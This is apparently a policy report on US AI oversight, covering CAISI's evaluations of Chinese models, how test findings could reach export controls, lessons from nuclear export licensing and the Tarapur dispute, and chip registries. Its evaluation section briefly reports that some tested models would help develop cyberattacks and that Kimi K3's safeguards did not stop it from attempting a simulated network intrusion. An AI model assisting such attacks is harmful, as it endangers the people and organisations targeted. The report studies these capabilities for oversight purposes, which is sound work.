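A second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), put a newer model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 solved 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop tests on which V4 did well.

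To combine the results, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 13. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

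In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

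Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be catching up with the best closed models in cyber skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes an analysis by the UK institute that found the gap had shrunk during the year. Clark cofounded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

### No known effect on an export decision

No public record shows that a CAISI evaluation has changed an export-control decision. BIS rarely has to explain its decisions, so a result could have influenced a license or a letter without outsiders knowing. But Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic cited no CAISI test, and BIS put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, about a year and a half before CAISI tested the company's GLM-5.2 model. Exporters need a license to supply foreign parties on the list with US-controlled goods. By the time of the test, Zhipu was calling itself Z.ai. NIST's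 *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of US models. The listing may have slowed Z.ai, but the company still built what was then the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The DeepSeek results had no obvious effect on chip policy either. Lutnick presented the first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and about two months later President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. An official who favors tight controls could read an eight-month lag as a sign that the controls are working, while another could say that China is too far behind for a few more chips to matter.

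BIS would benefit more from an estimate of how much of the lag comes from a shortage of chips, and how much a given shipment would shorten it. The V4 evaluation doesn't include one. It lists the chips CAISI used to run the model, but not the ones DeepSeek used to train it. Even with a good estimate, BIS would still have to find out who is buying the chips, which no test of a model can show.

Publication has also become less reliable. In June 2026, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The center still released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 afterward, so the order either had exceptions or wasn't strictly enforced. The reports later stopped, and in August Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press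 story carried by ABC News. BIS could still read an unpublished finding, but it would be under less pressure to act on it.

### From a test result to an export control

A CAISI finding would have to pass through five stages before it restricted anyone's exports.

| Stage | Who decides | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Test | CAISI | A developer refuses access to a closed model, or testers are busy |
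| Threat judgment | No designated office; probably the intelligence agencies or the White House | Nobody has agreed which score is dangerous |
| Referral to BIS | CAISI's director or the Secretary | No duty to refer and no deadline |
| Interagency review | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes with Treasury | The departments disagree or postpone the vote |
| Action | BIS, under the Secretary | Trade talks, White House objections or limits on BIS's legal reach |

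Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a new model that takes control of the target in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, as the best US models did in July. The company trained it on rented chips in Malaysia and is preparing a successor there.

CAISI can download the weights, so it doesn't need the company's permission to test them. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after that model's release, and this one could be just as quick. The score would show that the model is a capable hacking tool, but not whether the company works with the Chinese military or whether criminals have begun to use the model. Those are questions for the intelligence agencies, and CAISI's mission covers only unclassified evaluations.

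CAISI's director could then call BIS, wait for the Secretary, or go to the White House first. The administration's unpublished testing framework may specify a procedure.

If BIS wanted to add the company to the Entity List, it would submit the proposal to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs. A majority of the departments must agree, normally within 30 days, and a department that is outvoted can appeal through the same process as in a license dispute. BIS's regulations require specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe the company is involved, or might well become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Evidence that the company had supplied the model to a military hacking unit would meet that test, but a benchmark score alone probably wouldn't.

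The listing would come 58 days after release, allowing one week for testing, two for the intelligence agencies, one for the referral and 30 days for the vote. By then, people all over the world would have copies of the model. BIS could act within days by sending an is-informed letter to whoever supplies chips to the Malaysian data center, or it could use its November rule on rented compute. Either way, it could only slow the successor, because export controls can't recall weights that a foreign company has already published.

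The Secretary could speed up the middle of this process without Congress. A departmental order could require CAISI to refer any result above a set level to BIS within five days, and BIS to reply in writing within 15. It could also let a CAISI expert serve as a nonvoting adviser to the review committees, much as the Central Intelligence Agency does on export licenses. The referral level would need frequent updates, since a score that is alarming this year may be ordinary the next. A later Secretary could cancel the order, which is the main reason to put its requirements in a statute.

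### CAISI's place in the drafts

The Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it a quasi-regulator under a director appointed by the Secretary. Developers would have reported critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. CAISI would also have licensed the private assessors, and Commerce would have written the rules for the whole scheme.

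A bad result might still have had few consequences. Bullock points out that CAISI could have penalized a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The draft's sponsors also seem to have given little thought to exports. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists the agencies CAISI would work with, including the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. It mentions Commerce and NIST, but not BIS.

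The July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives most of the center's planned duties to the new Under Secretary for AI Security, without the earlier draft's special authority to hire experts at higher pay. CAISI would presumably continue under NIST's general powers. Commerce could then have three offices, including BIS, looking for people who understand frontier models. However, the new under secretary would have the same rank as the head of BIS, which would help when their offices disagree, whereas CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST.

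FRONTIER would also put fewer steps between testing a model and acting on the results. The Under Secretary would advise the Secretary, who could suspend a model's development or release without having to identify a foreign buyer or user to justify the order. The SAFE draft goes further and gives CAISI itself binding powers, including the power to enforce limits on companies' development of models. Under either bill, Commerce would need export controls mainly for chips and foreign companies, and would have less reason to extend them to American chatbots.

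### One Secretary over testing, enforcement and trade

Because the Commerce Department houses both model testing, at CAISI, and export controls, at BIS, the two offices can share scarce specialists, and a single Secretary can settle their disputes quickly.

That advantage has been shrinking. Citing The Information, Reuters reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. The three CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move in October would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. If CAISI answers to the White House and BIS answers to Lutnick, they share a department mostly in name. Some critics worry that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the tech industry, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The center had little protection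 even before this change. In April, officials asked a new director, Collin Burns, to resign, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

Developers may also cooperate less with a tester that can punish them. For the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI and the UK institute tested closed US models with their safeguards switched off, which shows the most a model can do. If a bad score could lose a company its foreign customers, volunteering this access would be risky. Pilots in the 1970s were similarly reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the agency had NASA collect the reports instead.

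Commerce could copy that arrangement by leaving voluntary research in NIST and giving compulsory tests to another office. But both offices would need testers, and there are barely enough for one. There are about six frontier developers, so it would be simpler to require access by law and accept that the companies will be less candid about anything the law doesn't cover. The regulator could still offer confidentiality for problems that a developer reports early and fixes.

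Trade promotion is harder to separate because it is one of the department's main jobs. Commerce is setting up a center to be the "primary national gateway" for exports of American AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The Secretary could hear from that center that a foreign government wants to buy an American model, and from CAISI that the same model is easy to hijack. BIS has long worked under a similar conflict, but Defense, State and Energy can appeal its licensing decisions beyond Commerce. No other department can make a comparable appeal if the Secretary ignores a test result.

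A statute could require CAISI to send each serious finding to the Defense and Energy Departments at the same time as it goes to the Commerce Secretary. It could also fund a second opinion from outside Commerce, because the Secretary could delay CAISI's report on a model but would have no authority over one from an Energy Department laboratory such as Los Alamos. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to ensure that the Energy Department's laboratories, as well as CAISI, can test advanced models independently (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

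## What divided nuclear licensing shows about split authority

If CAISI had to send its findings to Defense and Energy, those departments would have the same information as Commerce, but the law would still have to specify who decides when they disagree. Congress has dealt with this problem in civil nuclear power, where four federal bodies share control. In 1980, the nuclear safety regulator and the State Department disagreed about whether to allow a shipment of uranium to India, and the statute specified whose decision would prevail.

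### From one commission to four agencies

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to run the nuclear weapons program. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the commission of playing down hazards to protect the industry. At hearings on emergency cooling systems, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted standards it had adopted.

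The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, including exports of reactors and fuel. Research, promotion and weapons went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which still provides the framework for nuclear exports. The NRC kept the licensing of reactor and fuel exports, while the Energy Department could approve transfers of nuclear technology only with the State Department's agreement. The act also required the agencies to set deadlines, name the officials responsible for meeting them, and agree in advance on how to settle disputes.

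Congress had a political reason for giving export licensing to a safety regulator. The NRC has pointed out that Congress chose it partly for its independence, not only for its expertise. The NRC considered itself more sensitive than the executive branch to the need for full safeguards, the inspections and records that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

| Activity | Lead | Role of others |
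|---|---|---|
| Building and running a US plant | NRC | – |
| Exporting a reactor, its main parts or fuel (10 CFR Part 110) | NRC | State delivers the executive branch's judgment first |
| Sharing nuclear technology or helping a foreign program (10 CFR Part 810) | Energy | State must agree; Energy consults the NRC, Commerce and Defense |
| Exporting dual-use equipment | BIS | Defense, Energy and State review applications |
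| Agreements with other governments (section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act) | State | Energy helps negotiate, the NRC gives its views, the president approves, and Congress reviews |

The NRC doesn't apply its domestic safety standards to exports. In 1980, opponents of a reactor sale to the Philippines wanted the agency to consider the danger to people living near the site, which was close to volcanoes and earthquake faults. The NRC decided it had no authority to do so, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year. A safety regulator that took over chip licensing might similarly ignore what a foreign buyer planned to train, unless its statute required it to consider this.

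### One reactor sale

Suppose an American company wants to sell a small reactor to a utility in a country that has never bought one. Before it has anything to ship, the company needs a Part 810 authorization to discuss proprietary information with a foreign buyer, according to Commerce's guide *Agencies that Control U.S. Civil Nuclear Exports*. Energy has given general permission for some countries, but this one isn't on the list, so the company has to apply. State must also get written assurances from the buyer's government that it won't use the technology for weapons.

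This stage is slow. According to GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), the Department of Energy missed its 30-day target for the initial review in 80 of the 89 applications it processed from 2008 through 2013. Consultation with other agencies also had a 30-day target and exceeded it in 85 cases. The final stage took the longest and had no overall target. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* reports that the average rose from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400.

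The Department of Energy's authorization times later improved. The department reported an average of eight months for fiscal 2018 and six for fiscal 2019, though the 2019 figure leaves out three China cases that officials held for policy reasons (Department of Energy, 2020). In fiscal 2020, it issued 15 authorizations, which took nine months on average (Department of Energy, 2021).

Meanwhile, the State Department has to negotiate a section 123 agreement with the buyer's government, because the NRC can't license the reactor's export without one. Negotiations can take years, and Congress then has 90 days of session to review the agreement.

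The company next applies to the NRC for a Part 110 license. Under the law (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2155*), the executive branch has 60 days to decide whether the export would harm national security, and the Secretary of State can extend that deadline. The NRC should begin its own review at the same time. If it hasn't finished 60 days after receiving the executive branch's judgment, it must explain the delay to the company. After another 60 days, the president can generally authorize the export without waiting for the NRC, unless public proceedings or unanswered questions from the NRC have paused the deadline.

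The company also needs an NRC license for the fuel and a BIS license for dual-use equipment such as the turbine generator. Energy is involved again, as a reviewer of the BIS application. If the utility later wants to reprocess the used fuel or send it to a third country, it will usually need approval from Energy, with State's agreement.

| Approval | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Part 810 authorization | 9 months | Average, fiscal 2020 |
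| Section 123 agreement | Often years | No deadline for negotiation |
| Part 110 license | 4 months, or 6 before the president can normally step in | Statutory limits without extensions |
| BIS license | 2 months | Average, 2025 |

If the company waits for the Part 810 authorization before applying to the NRC, the two steps take about 13 months, even if everyone meets the NRC's timetable. The BIS application can run in parallel. But dividing the work among agencies doesn't explain all of this time, since one agency would still have to get assurances from a foreign government and might still hold a sensitive case for political reasons. (The NRC planned to revise its export rules in late August 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), so anyone borrowing from Part 110 should check the current text.)

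### Tarapur

General Electric built the Tarapur nuclear power station near Bombay in the 1960s, and the US government promised to supply its fuel. Under the 1978 act, a country not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state could get American reactor fuel only if it opened all its peaceful nuclear facilities to international inspectors, which India refused to do. This condition, called full-scope safeguards, would apply only to applications filed after September 10, 1979, and to earlier ones if the first shipment would leave after March 10, 1980.

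President Carter used the override procedure almost at once. In April 1978, he authorized a fuel shipment that the NRC had not approved, and the House voted 227 to 181 not to block it, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978). In March 1979, the NRC approved another shipment. John Ahearne, who later became NRC chairman, was encouraged that Prime Minister Morarji Desai's government had turned away from nuclear weapons.

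The 1980 dispute concerned two more fuel shipments, totaling 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and replacement parts. The State Department recommended the first shipment in March 1979. That August, after Desai's government had fallen, the NRC asked State what the change meant. State took almost nine months to answer. By then, the grace period had ended, and the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi, had not ruled out another nuclear explosion.

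On May 16, 1980, nine days after receiving State's answer, the NRC voted 4–0 to refuse all the applications. The fifth commissioner was absent but would have voted the same way. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) explains that the commissioners thought the full-scope condition now applied. State argued that it didn't, because the exporter had filed in time and reasonably expected to ship before March 1980. The commissioners objected that, on this reading, the executive branch could delay an application for years and the condition would still not apply. NRC lawyers also found that State seemed to have changed its position since 1978.

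The NRC also couldn't find that India had given the assurances the law required about explosives and reprocessing, and this objection covered the replacement parts too. India already held about 200 tons of used American fuel, and Commissioner Victor Gilinsky warned that India might reprocess it if supplies stopped. Reprocessing would yield more than a ton of plutonium, which India had not promised to keep out of explosives.

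Carter overrode the commissioners' refusal on June 19. To do so, he had to find that withholding the fuel would seriously prejudice US nonproliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardize national security. He didn't have to show that the commissioners had misread the statute. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), Carter argued that refusing could let India claim the United States had broken their agreement, which would free India to reprocess the used fuel. He also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

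Congress then had 60 days of session to block the export, which required a majority vote in both chambers. On September 18, the House voted 298 to 98 to block it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Six days later, the Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking it, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. Both parties were divided, with 24 Democrats and 22 Republicans opposing the sale, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*.

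To get this result, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie had promised Senator Frank Church in a letter that the administration would hold the second shipment until Tarapur needed it, consult Congress before sending it, and cancel it if India tested another device. The promises appear in the notes to *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980). India soon complained that the second shipment was overdue and that the delay could amount to an American default. It also did not change its policy on inspections. In 1982, France agreed to take over the fuel supply.

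Both sides in the Tarapur dispute claimed to be preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so it was not simply a contest between safety and diplomacy. Gilinsky feared that an exception for India would lead other countries to ask for one, while Carter feared losing control of fuel already in India. The commissioners considered whether India met the legal conditions and explicitly declined to recommend for or against the export, whereas Carter considered the consequences of refusing it.

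The procedure produced a final answer 131 days after the NRC's refusal. It also forced both sides to publish their reasons and helped senators get written promises. Commerce's June 2026 letters to Anthropic gave far less explanation.

### What a compute statute could borrow

The tie-breaker is the most useful part of the nuclear system. Suppose a friendly country's leading AI laboratory wants 50,000 advanced chips. State, Defense and BIS approve, but the safety regulator objects because the laboratory has no plan for controlling a dangerous model. Under a clause like the one used for Tarapur, the regulator would publish its refusal, and the president could override it after making a specific written finding. The regulator would lose some of these disputes, perhaps most, but the president couldn't quietly ignore its objections.

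Under the nuclear clause, the NRC can't issue an export license if the executive branch decides that the export would harm national security, but the clause doesn't require the NRC to issue a license when the executive branch approves. A compute statute should probably copy this, since a safety regulator has no special knowledge that would justify sending chips to a country the Defense Department considers hostile.

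Congress's part of the procedure needs to change, however, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can't overturn executive decisions by resolutions that never go to the president. A drafter could instead require a waiting period, during which Congress could pass an ordinary law to stop the export. The president could veto that law, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. In 1980, opponents of the export had two-thirds of the House but lacked a majority in the Senate. The waiting period would therefore mainly give Congress time to bargain, as Church did.

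Separating promotion from regulation is worth doing, but the separation can weaken over time. The Department of Energy has always had some commercial interests. GAO's *DOE's Control Over Nuclear Technology Exports* (1986) found that the department weighed six factors in its export decisions. Four resembled the NRC's standards, but the other two were whether a buyer could get the technology elsewhere and US political, economic and security interests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department that runs Part 810, now also helps reactor companies prepare for foreign markets. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes the agency's work helping ten companies build security and safeguards into their designs, partly to give the companies an edge over foreign competitors. That help can make reactors safer, but officials who have spent months improving a design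 may find it harder to refuse its export.

The NRC is under similar pressure despite its separation from the Department of Energy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules, with deadlines of 12 or 18 months for licensing decisions. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order told the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Taking a compute regulator out of Commerce would protect it from that department's export business, but not from a president who wanted faster approvals. The nuclear case still favors separation, because an agency also responsible for relations with India would have had less reason to refuse the Tarapur fuel.

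Naming a lead agency for each activity would prevent some disputes, provided the activities are clearly defined. GAO found the scope of Part 810 unclear even after decades of practice, and couldn't be confident that Energy interpreted it consistently. AI has several similarly unclear boundaries. A compute statute could leave chip exports and foreign customers' rented compute to BIS, and give domestic training runs to the safety regulator. It would then have to assign less obvious cases, such as an American developer that trains a model in Malaysia or sends unfinished weights to a foreign office. Leaving these to later agreements between the agencies would be risky, because each might assume that the other was handling them.

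The nuclear agencies also have two ways to reduce delay. The Department of Energy lets companies share many kinds of technology with approved countries without individual permission, and it added Thailand to the list in June 2026. A compute regulator could give similar standing approval to developers with good safety records, and withdraw it after a serious incident. Agencies can also reuse each other's work. Under a final rule from October 2026, the NRC can rely on earlier Energy or War Department approvals of a demonstration reactor when it reviews a commercial version. A safety regulator could accept tests by CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat them.

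Deadlines alone did much less. The 1978 act required them, but the Department of Energy missed its targets in about nine in ten cases. A compute statute could treat an agency's silence as consent to a routine chip sale to an ally, but a developer whose training run builds on a model known to be dangerous should have to wait for the agency's decision.

### Where chips and reactors differ

Nuclear export licensing involves few cases. The Department of Energy issued 15 Part 810 authorizations in fiscal 2020, while BIS processed about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners can debate a single shipment to Tarapur, but they couldn't review every chip order as closely.

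Chips are also much easier to move and hide than reactors, which stay where they are built. About 3,200 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 operations in three months, would fit in 400 servers weighing around 50 tonnes. That is somewhat more than the Tarapur fuel weighed, but customs officers see servers every day, and a buyer can resell them to almost anyone.

A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so the supplier can regularly reconsider whether to keep providing it. This leverage was limited at Tarapur, where India could threaten to reprocess the fuel it already had. Chip suppliers have even less leverage, because chips keep working for years after delivery and the seller can withhold only repairs, some software and newer chips. An export review therefore has to get more right before the sale, or the government needs continuing power over how the buyer uses the chips, as BIS now claims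 for some rented compute.

Disputes between agencies would also have to be settled faster for AI than for nuclear reactors. A nine-month delay is tolerable for a reactor that will run for 60 years, but even the 131-day Tarapur dispute lasted more than four times as long as a 29-day training run. If the regulator and another agency disagreed about whether a run could continue, they would need a decision within days, and the law would have to specify whether the run had to stop in the meantime.

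Training also leaves no physical material to count. The Tarapur applications listed the uranium-235 in each shipment to a tenth of a kilogram, and Gilinsky could estimate how much plutonium the used fuel contained. Inspectors can compare such figures with what they find at the plant. A training run produces a file that someone can copy without removing the original, and the file's size doesn't show how many operations went into it. The nearest equivalent to a material count is a record of chip-hours, which gives only a rough upper limit on the computation.

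Nuclear agencies can divide their work partly because the hazards differ. A reactor accident threatens people nearby, while diverted fuel might become a bomb, and preventing each requires different experts. An AI model's ability to find software flaws makes it dangerous whether the user is in Texas or at a foreign intelligence agency. Splitting model testing between a domestic regulator and an export agency would therefore duplicate more work than the nuclear split does.

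These differences are reasons not to copy the whole nuclear system, but they matter less for the tie-breaker, which depends on disputes being few, not on any physical property. To keep disputes few, Congress could limit the tie-breaker to exports large enough to support frontier training, such as clusters equivalent to several thousand H100s (counting related orders together), and leave smaller orders to BIS's ordinary review.

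## Dividing chip registries and reports between two agencies

A limit that counts related chip orders together works only if officials know who already holds which chips. They could look this up in a chip registry, an official record of who holds AI chips and where. BIS has parts of such a record for chips that go abroad, and several proposals would give a safety regulator other parts. If each agency builds its own registry, companies may have to report the same cluster twice, and the two records may not match.

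### Existing and proposed records

Export license applications show BIS the buyer, the number of chips and the stated use, but only for sales that need a license. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Because a license describes a planned sale, it also can't show where the chips are two years later.

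The Chip Security Act would fill that gap for chips abroad. It is close to passing because on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed. The final text was not yet public on December 4.

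The House version offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give Commerce a year to require a way of checking that exported AI chips haven't reached China or another embargoed country. Commerce could accept on-site inventories, electronic location checks, or periodic statements from a reliable American operator that all its chips are accounted for. It could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, but it wouldn't have to. It also wouldn't have to require a kill switch or a location check that needs hardware changes. Reports to BIS about failed checks would be optional too. The Senate version seems stricter. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, it would require location checks within 180 days and make licensed exporters promptly report credible signs of diversion.

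In an electronic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, that would show that a chip sold there isn't in Shenzhen. The check couldn't distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, or show who is using the chip.

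The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026), which makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the more serious objection that attackers could exploit the location feature itself.

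The July text of FRONTIER, a safety bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a public register of large developers. Developers would not have to list chips or data centers, but a privately held developer would have to name everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it in the past five years. The senators' *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* would have come closer to a chip registry, through reports from companies that sell or rent computing power.

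### BIS's 2024 reporting rule

The nearest thing to a domestic registry was a rule that BIS proposed in September 2024, using the Defense Production Act. The Federal Register (2024) text had two triggers:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second for AI training, connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits a second.

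The rule covered American companies, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Every quarter, a covered company would email BIS about its runs and clusters, including any it planned for the next six months. The notices would be due on April 15, July 15, October 15, and January 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

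The questions would cover security during training, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. It had already tested the idea with a mandatory survey in January 2024.

Under the quarterly schedule, a developer could finish a training run before having to report it. If it decided on April 20 to start a 29-day run on May 1, its next notice wouldn't be due until July 15, about six weeks after the run ended. BIS's questions could then take another month. Developers usually plan large runs further ahead, but they can also change their plans the day after filing.

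The rule would also have made it hard to match training runs to clusters. A cloud company would have reported the cluster and its tenant would have reported the run, but neither would have had to name the other. President Biden's order required companies to report their clusters' locations, yet the rule's required questions covered only models. BIS could have added questions about where the cluster was and which cloud company or tenant was involved.

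BIS never finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the rule was based.

### The reports one cluster would owe

Suppose an American cloud company buys 100,000 H100-class chips in the United States and installs them in Texas. An American developer rents them all and uses 80,000 for a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which takes about 43 days at 40 percent utilization. The developer's subsidiary in Singapore uses the other 20,000 over the internet for experiments.

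| Law or proposal | Who reports to whom | Content and units | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | Nobody | – | – | In force, but these chips stay in the country |
| Chip Security Act, House text | Nobody | – | – | Pending; covers only chips that go abroad |
| BIS's 2024 rule | Cloud company to BIS | Cluster speed, in operations a second | Quarterly | Never finished |
| BIS's 2024 rule | Developer to BIS | Size of the run, in total operations; security and test results | Quarterly, with answers in 30 days | Never finished |
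| Commerce's 2024 cloud-customer proposal | Cloud company to Commerce | Foreign customer's identity, if it trains a large model that could aid cyberattacks | Within 15 days | Proposed January 2024 |
| 2024 senators' framework | Chip seller and cloud company to the oversight body | Large purchases and rentals, no unit set | Not set | Never enacted |
| S.2938 | Developer to Energy | Code, data, weights and training details | On request | In committee |
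| FRONTIER, July text | Developer to the Under Secretary | Names, offices, owners and contacts | Yearly | Pending |
| FRONTIER, July text | Developer to the Under Secretary | Written summary of risks from internal use | Every three months | Pending |
| FRONTIER, July text | Developer to the Under Secretary | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Pending |
| California law | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents; risks from internal use | Within 15 days; every three months | Enacted |
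| New York law | Developer to the state | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Enacted |

Only the two state laws would currently require this company to file anything, and neither requires information about chips. Duplicate reporting would become a problem only if Congress passed several of these proposals. For now, the federal government has no regular way to learn that the cluster exists.

If the same cluster were in Malaysia, BIS would know far more about the chips. The cloud company would need a license, or could file reports instead because it is American. Under the House text, it would also have to show that the chips were still there, perhaps with a signed statement. The developer would still have to file the same state reports, plus any that FRONTIER required if that bill passed. BIS would have a record of the chips and the safety regulator would have a record of the developer, but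 neither agency would necessarily know about the training run.

### Where two registries would disagree

If Congress gave BIS a record of clusters and the safety regulator a record of training runs, the two records would differ in several ways, even if both companies in the Texas example reported honestly.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the Texas cluster's maximum is either 9.9 × 10^19 or about 2 × 10^20. The 2024 rule set a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second but didn't specify a number format, so the company could have argued that its cluster fell just below the threshold.

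BIS already has a better unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,840 with either 16-bit numbers (990 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (1,980 × 8). The whole cluster comes to about 1.6 billion units whichever format the developer uses.

**Size.** The owner would report 100,000 chips, and the developer would report a run on 80,000. At full speed, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.75 × 10^26 operations in 43 days, roughly three times what the developer reported. The difference is innocent, because the subsidiary's chips account for up to 0.75 × 10^26 operations and the main group could have performed the other 1.8 × 10^26 in the time it spent waiting for data. But the two reports would also be consistent with a second run above 10^26 operations, and ruling that out would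 require the usage logs.

Chip records and customer records can correctly give different locations for the same computing. A chip record would put all 100,000 chips in Texas, while a customer record would put a fifth of their use in Singapore. An official searching for foreign use in a database of chip locations would miss the use in Singapore.

Two agencies' chip counts can differ because they are updated at different times. If a company has 100,000 H100s and 5 percent fail each year, it replaces about 1,250 a quarter. A registry that updates with each delivery could differ from a quarterly one by that many chips, even if both are accurate when updated. That is well above the roughly 750 H100s that can trigger BIS's licensing rule for rented compute abroad.

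### What ECRA allows BIS to share

Officials could resolve most of these differences by checking each other's records, but BIS might not be willing to share its files. ECRA's confidentiality clause, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), covers license applications and anything companies must report under the act. BIS must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

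The clause restricts "public disclosure", and another federal agency isn't the public, so BIS could arguably give license data to a safety regulator. But it wouldn't have to, because the clause only requires agencies to share relevant information with agencies that enforce ECRA, and a safety regulator normally wouldn't be one of them. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority, so a cautious lawyer at BIS would probably want explicit permission from Congress.

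Restrictions on sharing other data would depend on the statute used to collect it. The House text of the Chip Security Act applies ECRA's confidentiality clause to the new chip records. Information collected under the Defense Production Act has stricter protection, because officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. If BIS collected a cluster's speed under one statute and its location under another, it might be free to share only one of the two.

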